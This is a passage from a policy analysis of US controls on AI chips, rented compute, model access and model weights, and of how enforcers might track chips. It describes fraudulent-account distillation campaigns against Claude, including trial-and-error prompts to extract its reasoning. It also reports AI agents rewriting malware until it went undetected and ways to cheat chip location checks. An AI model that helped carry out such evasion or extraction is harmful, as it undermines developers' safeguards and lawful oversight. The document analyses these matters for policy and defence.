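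Export controls may not have caused the growth. Beijing has promoted domestic chips for more than a decade, and it held back H200s in Hong Kong rather than let its companies use them. Freer American sales might do less to weaken Huawei than critics of the controls expect, because the Chinese government can restrict imports whenever Huawei needs customers. The separate controls on chipmaking machines also limit how fast Huawei can expand, whatever the demand.

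This objection is also in some tension with the claim that many chips get past the controls. A Chinese company that can get smuggled Nvidia chips has less need of Huawei's, so easy, cheap smuggling would weaken the push towards domestic chips as well as the controls. The high black-market premium on Nvidia's newest chips also suggests that Huawei's don't yet satisfy Chinese buyers. In the longer term, though, domestic production may well do more than smuggling to make the controls irrelevant.

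### How far the controls hold

| Sense of "hold" | At present | If AI agents run whole schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Fails against many individual buyers; holds in part for China as a whole | Weakens, mainly through many orders of a few servers each |
| Delay | Short for the first chips, longer for large quantities | Shrinks, because agents can replace refused orders quickly |
| Cost | Holds strongly for the newest chips | Holds while those chips remain scarce |

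The conclusion about delay is the least certain, because few of the cases include both the date of an order and the date it reached China. Zheng's group was still looking for partners in March 2024, ten months after it started. But dealers in China were already quoting prices for B300 servers by about the end of 2025, within months of Nvidia's first deliveries. The most important delay for an AI developer is the time it takes to collect enough chips for a large cluster, and the cases provide little evidence about that.

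The strongest chokepoint is the small number of makers. All the cases involve Nvidia chips, and most of the servers came from a handful of manufacturers. An agent's orders end up with the same few suppliers however many front companies it registers. A supplier that added up its sales by delivery address, payer and freight company could find links that no individual reseller would see. But the Taiwanese and Super Micro cases show that this chokepoint depends on the supplier's staff, and a smuggler needs to corrupt only one person with enough authority.

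Large orders are easy to trace, but automation threatens this chokepoint the most. Company-1 attracted attention by buying more and more servers, and a network of small buyers would avoid that attention. Sellers could respond by requiring site visits for smaller orders, but they would have to make more visits, and honest small customers would face the same delay as smugglers. A rule that based visits on the total shipped to linked buyers would be harder to evade, provided someone could discover the links.

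The servers' bulk is a more lasting obstacle. Smugglers had to rent warehouses, repack boxes and build replicas because an inspector can walk into a building and look for a machine. Nvidia argues that diversion gets harder as systems grow larger and more complex. That is plausible for its newest racks, which hold 72 chips, weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling. But most of the servers in these cases were smaller machines that fit in a crate, and Nvidia still sells them. Bulk also only helps if an inspector visits and can tell a working server from a replica, or if the chip can report its location.

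## Judging controls on rented chips, model access and model weights

Smugglers have to get a server past customs and into a building with enough power. A company that rents chips abroad, or pays for answers from an American model, needs only an account, a means of payment and a believable identity, and software handles those better than any other part of illicit buying. Automation can add only so much to chip smuggling because people still have to move the crates. Rented chips and model accounts have no such limit, so ten times as many attempts could mean close to ten times the leakage.

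The supplier still keeps the chips or the model, so it can watch a customer and cut off its access at any time. But a thief can take model weights over the internet, and nobody can switch them off afterwards.

### Rented chips

Renting chips on a large scale took very little deception because it was generally lawful. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia has 36,000 B200 chips, equal to about 90,000 H100s, more than a hundred times the level at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the supplier, Aolani Cloud, had about $100 million of hardware before the deal and was adding more than $2.5 billion. The committee also cites a report that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres.

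The November rule should end that if data centres obey it. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have a grace period until February, so nobody can measure the rule's effect yet. In April the House Select Committee on the CCP had called restrictions on cloud access "non-existent". Its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the new rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

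Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries already faced a stricter rule for chips they buy themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is located. BIS repeated this in guidance issued in May 2026.

Sales inside the United States are a bigger gap. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the US had obtained Nvidia chips, and that some then leased or sold them to companies in South-East Asia. The first sale needs no export licence because it is domestic. Sending the chips on to Malaysia now requires one, unless the exemption for American-owned buyers applies. But the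 owner could also leave the chips in Texas and rent them out over the internet, which controls on hardware exports may not cover.

#### Large jobs and small ones

Training a model on 100,000 rented H100s for 90 days would cost $432 million, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The chips would have to be in one place, or in a few closely linked places, because they exchange results constantly during training. Few companies can supply such a cluster, and any that did would want to know who was paying. By contrast, adjusting an existing model on 64 chips for two weeks would cost about $43,000 at the same rate, which is an unremarkable order from a start-up.

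A developer could have trained one of the best Chinese models of two years ago without crossing the licensing threshold, but could not train a leading model of late 2026 that way. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, released in December 2024, puts the training at about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links. The same work would take about five months on 760 H100s, roughly the most that a data centre could supply without a licence.

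AI agents could register fifty companies, rent below the threshold from fifty providers and move the work whenever a provider closed an account. To stop this, someone would have to discover that the fifty tenants were connected. Splitting work this way suits experiments, answering users' questions and producing training data, which can run as separate jobs, but it works poorly for a single huge training run. Automation therefore threatens the control mostly through rentals below the threshold. Evaders will get access to big clusters only if a provider is complicit or fails to check who is behind its tenant.

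#### Checking the tenant

Congress has considered two bills. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips as it controls exports, and in April 2026 the House committee was still urging Congress to pass it. The milder Cloud Security Act, which Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that depends on revenue from Chinese tenants has little reason to report them. Arnold would back his proposed customer checks with liability standards, which would at least give cloud companies a legal incentive to comply.

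Checks at sign-up have a more basic weakness. A company in Singapore with a real office and a real director can rent the chips and give its password to engineers in Shenzhen, so that only the login crosses a border. A provider would do better to keep checking who logs in, where the money comes from and whether the tenant has any visible use for what it rents. But these checks take staff time, and a careful tenant can hide the engineers' location by routing their traffic through Singapore.

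As of December 2026, the control denies Chinese developers very little. From February it could deny them the largest legal clusters, which they most need for training leading models, but it will probably never deny them small ones. It should delay a developer by months if it has to replace a large cluster, and by days if it needs 64 chips. The added cost looks modest so far, since a lawful tenant pays roughly the market price and a hidden one pays a middleman's fee on top.

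A good argument against tightening the rule further is that it could push developers from renting chips to smuggling them. Rented chips are the only way around the controls that the supplier can shut off. The House committee cites reports that DeepSeek has several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, and American officials can do nothing about those. If more developers turned to smuggling, the United States could no longer see what they were doing and would lose a way to stop them. However, a developer can download its finished model when training ends, and cutting off its access after that denies it only future computing time, which weakens the argument.

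### Model access and distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers, because the new model can learn the method as well as the result. Distillation is common and not itself illegal. American developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so Chinese developers who want to distil Claude have to gain access under false pretences.

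Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. The first three rows below come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), and the rest from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one request and its reply.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
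| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
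| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of that growth may come from better detection, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the counts. Anthropic also has a stake in the issue because it supports export controls and competes with the distillers. But other developers also describe hostile distillation. The House committee reports that OpenAI traced most of the hostile distillation on its platform to China, and that Google found one campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

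#### How Anthropic noticed

A single request from a distiller looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic linked other accounts to Moonshot by matching details in their requests to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, then compared the campaign's timing with the company's published plans.

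Some of these were careless mistakes that AI agents could avoid. Volume is harder to disguise. At its peak, Alibaba was making nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, far more than most people type. Moonshot was more discreet, relaying almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests a day per account, which could pass for ordinary use.

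At six a day per account, Alibaba's whole campaign would have needed about 270,000 accounts. Software can fill in the sign-up forms, but the campaign would also have needed as many email addresses and payment methods, and a large supply of internet connections that didn't all appear to come from one office in Hangzhou. These are all for sale, so the limit is how much the buyer can spend, though it is the closest thing to a physical limit in this trade.

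#### How quickly the accounts come back

Resellers supply most of the access. They open accounts in bulk using false identities and fake or stolen cards, then sell access to them to customers in China. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary users. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

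The same thing happened with a platform that served life-science researchers, some of them at military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relays it used, but the operator was back within days.

This market is open to anyone. The House committee found a reseller that advertises to users whom American companies have repeatedly banned. It also found a wholesaler that supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Programmers have copied and modified the two main public relay programs about 11,000 times. By comparison, a broker who wants 256 chips has to find a careless distributor and may get only one chance with each.

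Distillers can also learn by trial and error. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer then used the few that had worked in a much larger campaign. Chip smugglers could in theory learn from refused applications in the same way, but no distributor would answer 12,000 of them.

These campaigns are the best evidence so far of automated evasion at scale, although much of the automation seems to be ordinary software. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. AI did some of the work too, as when the Chinese company SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor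 the training runs.

#### Who is responsible, and how much it explains

The agencies' advisory, issued in September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. It describes distillation as the "critical core" of their development and says that the Chinese government probably knew about it. It also states that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That can't be true as written, because R1 came out in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The claim could be true of a later version of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating.

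*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that in July talks Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false identities and stolen cards. The investigation, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, also found disagreement over how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

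The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation improved a model. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, the total would be about 300 billion, or about 2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers use such data late in training, when a small amount of good material can greatly change a model's behaviour. Anthropic says that in its own research distillation gave significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one with the distilled data and one without. A Chinese developer could easily run this test but has strong reasons not to publish the result.

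Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. This is only partly right. At V3's rate, one pass through 300 billion tokens would take 760 H100s about three days, so a developer could train on the distilled data while staying below the rental threshold. Building the model that learns from the data takes far more computing, as does reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and having its attempts scored. Chip controls therefore limit those two stages much more than they limit distillation.

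Officials in Washington don't entirely agree with one another either. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar models more cheaply (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He argued that such models might not keep up as developers got better at blocking distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry Chinese developers much, and the growth from 16 million exchanges to 190 million supports that doubt so far.

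Putting a company on the Entity List seems to make little difference. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, and eighteen months later it was rotating through 273 accounts to extract Claude's reasoning. The list governs exports, and ordinary account access doesn't count as an export. The House committee wants Congress to define hostile distillation as a controlled transfer of technology and prosecutors to treat it as industrial espionage. That would strengthen American companies' legal position against resellers that American courts can reach, but it would help less against resellers in China.

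#### Keeping the strongest models back

A developer can also sell its strongest model only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil that model, although seven Chinese developers had targeted its models on general sale. An applicant for Mythos has to be a real organisation with a reason to use it, and such applicants are much harder to produce in bulk than email addresses.

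Safeguards on a particular ability can have a similar effect. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged to be less protected. An ability is therefore only as well protected as it is by the least careful developer with a comparable model. The safeguards against hacking also evidently did not protect everything else, since the three agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

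A developer that restricts a model loses most of its customers, and Anthropic briefly lost all of them in June when the government demanded a licence. Companies can accept that loss to restrict a few dangerous abilities, but probably not to restrict everything that makes a model worth copying.

For models on general sale, then, controls on access fail to deny Chinese developers what they want. They fail even more clearly against small users. Chinese military researchers have trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Banning an account delays its user by days at most. The control does somewhat reduce the quality of what leaks, since Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and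 a summary is less useful as training data. It hardly raises the price of access. The committee found resellers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao offering Claude for a fraction of the official price, whereas smuggled chips sell at a premium. For restricted models, the control holds in all three senses, as far as outsiders can tell.

Resold transcripts are the most serious problem for account checks. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from companies that had logged them. MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its users' conversations. These users may be ordinary programmers doing real work. Anthropic may not find a distiller however carefully it inspects their traffic, because the distiller buys the transcripts later.

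### Model weights

Weights are an AI company's most valuable asset, and they fit on a disk. They consist of numbers called parameters, and a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits a second could send that in about 13 minutes, but at 10 megabits a second it would take about nine days. A developer can therefore protect its weights by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025.

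#### Theft

Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. They proposed five levels of security. The highest should stop most attacks by the most capable governments, but they thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The study is more than two years old, and developers publish little that outsiders could use to grade their security today.

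Attackers have improved in the meantime. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security software detected the group's malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another case, criminals used AI to help steal more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, about the size of the hypothetical model. In one of their intrusions, they went from a developer's stolen password token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. AI agents can evidently do much of the work of stealing weights.

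None of these victims appears to have lost the weights of a leading model, and AI developers ought to guard their weights better than a typical company guards its customer records. The best public evidence of spying on AI developers concerns supercomputers rather than weights. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 1,000 files on the company's AI supercomputers while he secretly worked for a start-up in China. As an insider, he needed no AI to take them. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, since a government that had stolen a model would keep quiet and the victim might not know.

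A thief would still need chips to use the model, but not many. One server with eight B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the example model with memory left over for running it. A smuggler could supply one such server. Chip controls would stop the thief from serving millions of users, but an intelligence agency could still run a few copies.

#### Publication

When a developer publishes weights, anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for everyone.

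American law has had no general rule against publishing or exporting model weights since BIS removed its control on them, which was never enforced. Such a rule would bind American developers, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model on one independent index on 3 December. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best American models.

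That gap limits what any control on weights can protect. Suppose that open-weight models match a new American model after six months. A thief who stole the American model's weights on the day of release would gain a six-month lead, and one who took four months to get in would gain two. After six months, stealing them would bring little benefit. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, shortens the gap further. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, according to the American agencies, and it publishes its weights, so people in China can download for free some of the capabilities that Anthropic refuses to sell there. Anthropic warns that distilled models don't retain its safeguards.

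A delay of a few months can matter a great deal for some abilities. If a model can find weaknesses in widely used software, its developer can give the software's makers time to repair them before attackers have a comparable model. The delay matters much less for a model that writes better marketing copy. The case for a strict control on weights therefore depends on a small number of dangerous abilities, and on whether defenders use the time.

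For unpublished weights, denial appears to hold at present, but one successful theft would end it completely, because the thief would get the whole model, whereas a chip smuggler might bring in only a third of what his customer wanted. However good the security is, the control can't delay access for longer than the unpublished model's lead over open-weight models. Obtaining the weights stays expensive as long as a thief has to break into a well-defended company. Once the weights are public, getting them costs almost nothing, and the control no longer denies or delays access either.

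Developers have reason to spend heavily on securing model weights, even though a rival can get much of their value through accounts. That is the most persuasive objection to the spending, and Chinese developers collected 190 million exchanges without, as far as is known, stealing a single file. But a distilled copy is weaker than the original and has to be trained first, while a stolen model works at full strength on the first day and the thief can remove its safeguards. Accounts also leave records that the developer can search. A theft of weights may leave none, so a developer that neglected their security might not learn that they had been stolen.

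## Judging what enforcers can automate in reply

A chip has a physical location, and buying it leaves records with sellers, banks and carriers, whereas stolen model weights can disappear without a trace. Enforcers can use location verification to check where a chip is after its sale, and machine learning to pick out a few suspicious orders and payments from many ordinary ones.

### Timing a signal

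Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a message to a chip and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Another machine can't easily answer in the chip's place, because recent AI chips sign the reply with a secret cryptographic key that they hold.

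Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal sent from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back would take at least 25 milliseconds through fibre, or about 17 by radio at the speed of light. An AI agent can forge a lease for a Malaysian data centre, but it can't get a reply from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds.

Replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables take detours and every router adds a delay. The verifier has to set a looser time limit to avoid rejecting chips that are where they should be, and each extra millisecond allows a chip to be about 100 km farther away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China,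 but it may not distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen. Vietnam is also difficult, since a 10-millisecond limit from Hanoi would accept a chip in Guangzhou, about 800 km away.

The method is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At American prices, $12.5 million would buy roughly 31 servers with eight B300 chips each. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

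The paper also lists ways to cheat. An evader could take over a landmark or use fast private fibre to exploit the slack in the limit. Slowing the replies might also mislead a system that works out a position from several landmarks. But the simplest response is to disconnect the chip, which then keeps working in China without replying to the landmarks. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't reply either, so an honest delivery and a diverted one look the same at first.

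A chip's failure to respond is useful information only if someone knows which chips should be responding, so the paper recommends a central register of chips and their locations. Even then, the method detects diversion but doesn't prevent it. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are right, about 16,000 chips went to China in three weeks. At that pace, an alarm that took 30 days to sound would come after more than 20,000 chips had been diverted. But the seller could then refuse the buyer's next order, which would be a great improvement on the present system, where an arrest can come two years after the last shipment.

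### Nvidia's monitoring software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that data-centre operators could choose to install to monitor their chips' performance. It can also indicate where the chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines data from the servers with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone imported more chips than that.

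On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the free tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date. It had reportedly already made monitoring a condition of official partner status in South-East Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

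The operator runs the software on its own machines and can switch it off. A customer that wants more chips has a reason to leave it on if Nvidia stops selling to customers whose chips stop reporting. A front company set up for a single order has no such reason. The requirement also seems to leave out American resellers such as EarthMade, and front companies that pose as something other than a cloud provider. It should therefore work best against large, long-term customers, through which the largest known leaks have passed.

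### A radio inside the chip

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that the operator could not switch off without stopping the chip. Future AI chips would have a 5G radio in the same package, and each approved data centre would have a small base station run by a licensed phone company. The signal would bypass the operator's computers, which are a large source of unpredictable delay.

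How far away a cheat can hide depends on how much honest replies vary:

hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

A smuggler would have to relay the base station's signal through fibre to the chip's actual location. In simulations, the researchers set the time limit so that 99.9 per cent of legitimate replies would pass, then lengthened the relay until the chip failed the timing check.

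| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 milliseconds | 3.11 milliseconds |
| Time limit | 56.40 milliseconds | 5.72 milliseconds |
| Hidden distance by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length at which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The formula gives almost twice the distance at which every ordinary 5G reply failed, because it is based on each relayed reply being as fast as the fastest honest one. Ordinary 5G does badly because a device often has to wait its turn to transmit, and that wait can hide the delay a relay adds.

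Each time a chip passes a check, it gets a short-lived electronic lease, and it stops computing when the lease runs out. An earlier proposal would have permanently locked any chip that failed once. That rule disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks when applied to the simulated replies, whereas the leases never stopped an honest chip for longer than one check. The verifier also flags any chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip should fail about one, so if failures are independent, its chance of a false flag is around one in a million. This flagging rule caught all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay.

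This would let location verification deny the buyer a working chip, rather than only detect diversion. But it exists only in simulation, with one chip for each base station and no other traffic, while a real site might have thousands of chips. It also needs new hardware, so it can't affect chips already in China, and it assumes that nobody can open the package and bypass the lock. A government laboratory with years to work on one chip might manage that, but AI agents that register companies and write emails wouldn't help.

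### Asking for the chip back

Some checks don't depend on signals. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests choosing chips at random by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or trade office. If a company had diverted 100 of its 1,000 chips, a request for 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip, and a request for five would have a 41 per cent chance. If 37 per cent were missing, the share suggested by Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed, a request for five would have a 90 per cent chance.

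The paper predicts little disruption, because data centres replace about 0.45 per cent of such chips each year anyway. That is four or five in a fleet of 1,000, so a request for 30 would be a noticeable nuisance, but five would not. A smuggler could fly a chip back from Shenzhen within the deadline or put the right serial number on a replica. But he would have to do this for whichever chips the inspector named, interrupting a customer's work each time.

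Video inspections are cheaper, but AI makes them less reliable because an evader could show the inspector generated video of a fake data centre. The paper's remedy is for the inspector to make unexpected requests, such as asking the staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. That works only while generated video can't keep up with the requests, which may not be for long. Fixed cameras that film one another would be harder to fool, especially alongside laser scanners.

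### Is the Chip Security Act law?

It is not law, as of early December 2026. Accounts of its progress differ because a committee has approved the bill itself while congressional leaders have separately agreed to add it to a larger one. Its history so far is:

- On 15 May 2025 eight members of the House introduced it (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)).
- In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously.
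- In July lawmakers moved to put it and two other export-control bills into the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).
- On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed.

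Congressional leaders have not yet released the final text of the combined defence bill, which Congress still has to pass and the president has to sign. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good.

Even then, the Act may not lead to tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the committee's text at length. The text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. That mechanism could be signal timing, but it could also be "periodic" inspections or inventories. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for inspections unless they are unannounced. The trial on Chilean fish markets supports this, since sellers learned to get around predictable visits.

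The deadline in the original bill was 180 days. If the Act becomes law this month, the first requirements might not apply until December 2027, and Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms could take about four years. A separate clause would make companies report chips whose location they can't confirm. That may be the most useful part, because it would prevent sellers from quietly ignoring a chip that doesn't respond.

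### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that "of course" the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Still, Nvidia now plans to require its own tracking tool abroad, which makes it hard to argue that a basic version is infeasible.

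Security is a more serious concern. Critics fear that any channel that lets outsiders query a chip could become a backdoor, or a kill switch that disables it. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that signal timing needs only a software update and uses Nvidia's existing secure channels. It also quotes an earlier version of the bill, which said that nothing in it required a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

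That reply is convincing for signal timing, which sends a message and measures a delay. It doesn't cover the 5G proposal, which would stop chips on purpose. Anyone who took over the system that issues the leases could shut down whole data centres, and a foreign government might not want an American regulator to have that power. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and verify it before the chip could connect, so this argument is likely to grow.

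Privacy depends on what the software collects. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the time it took to reply, but Fleet Intelligence also monitors how the chips perform, which could reveal something about the work they are doing. This also matters to companies that rent chips, and *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) sets out what they should clarify with their provider. A law could limit collection to the data a location check needs.

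Opponents also warn of lost sales. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues that the chip provisions would harm the American industry. A buyer in Jakarta might prefer a chip that doesn't report to the US government. For now, that buyer would have trouble finding one as good, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Chinese companies want them too. The argument will get stronger if Huawei starts to export chips in large numbers.

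### Screening, and the problem of false alarms

Location checks start after the sale. To stop an illicit order before then, a seller, bank or customs service has to spot it among the legitimate ones, and machine learning can examine far more records than people can.

The best-known tests come from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Its Project Hertha, run with the Bank of England, examined what the operator of a payment system could find by analysing payments between all its banks. On artificial data, this analysis helped banks find 12 per cent more illicit accounts than they would have found alone, and 26 per cent more when the pattern of crime was new to the software. Project Aurora, an earlier experiment that also used artificial data, found up to three times as many complex money-laundering schemes when institutions analysed their data together, with up to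 80 per cent fewer false alarms.

The result for unseen patterns is encouraging, because AI agents will presumably keep inventing new ones. But a gain of 26 per cent is modest, since a bank that would have found 100 such accounts would now find 126. Artificial criminals are probably easier to catch than real evaders, who change their methods when a bank closes an account.

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when crime is rare. If 1,000 of a million shipments are illicit, a tool that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones will produce 900 hits and 19,980 false alarms, so only about 4 per cent of its flags are right. The table shows how that share changes under other assumptions. These are all invented, except that the second row uses Aurora's best result.

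| Situation | Illicit shipments flagged | Honest shipments flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 900 | 19,980 | 4 per cent |
| 80 per cent fewer false alarms | 900 | 3,996 | 18 per cent |
| Ten times as many illicit shipments among the million | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31 per cent |
| A second, independent check of everything flagged | 810 | 400 | 67 per cent |
| Only 10,000 AI-server shipments, 1,000 of them illicit | 900 | 180 | 83 per cent |

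The third row shows a result that helps enforcers a little. When evaders automate and send many more orders, a larger share of the flags will be right, although someone then has to deal with 9,000 real cases. The last row shows why licences for particular countries are valuable even to an agency that can't investigate much, because they gather most of the risky orders into one small group. This works on the first leg of a journey, when the papers usually list the goods as servers, but fails on the last leg, when the papers list them as "adapter modules".

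The second check has this effect only if it is independent of the first, so a reply from the chip is much better than another look at the buyer's paperwork.

A flag that is right 4 per cent of the time is enough to justify asking questions about a shipment, but not seizing it. The tool flagged 20,880 shipments. Choosing that many at random would catch about 21 illicit ones, so the tool is 43 times better than chance. But the flags are hard to follow up. If an officer can visit 100 buyers a year, visiting everyone the tool flagged would take 209 officers a full year.

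AI could help enforcers most by checking flagged buyers. An agent could write to each buyer, ask for records, compare the answers with public sources and pass doubtful cases to an officer. In the inspection game, where a catch is worth $20,000 to the agency, cutting the cost of an inspection from $1,000 to $100 would lower the stable rate of illicit orders from 5 to 0.5 per cent. The agency would then also have reason to inspect the small orders that evaders create by splitting up large ones, even if each catch were worth only $500.

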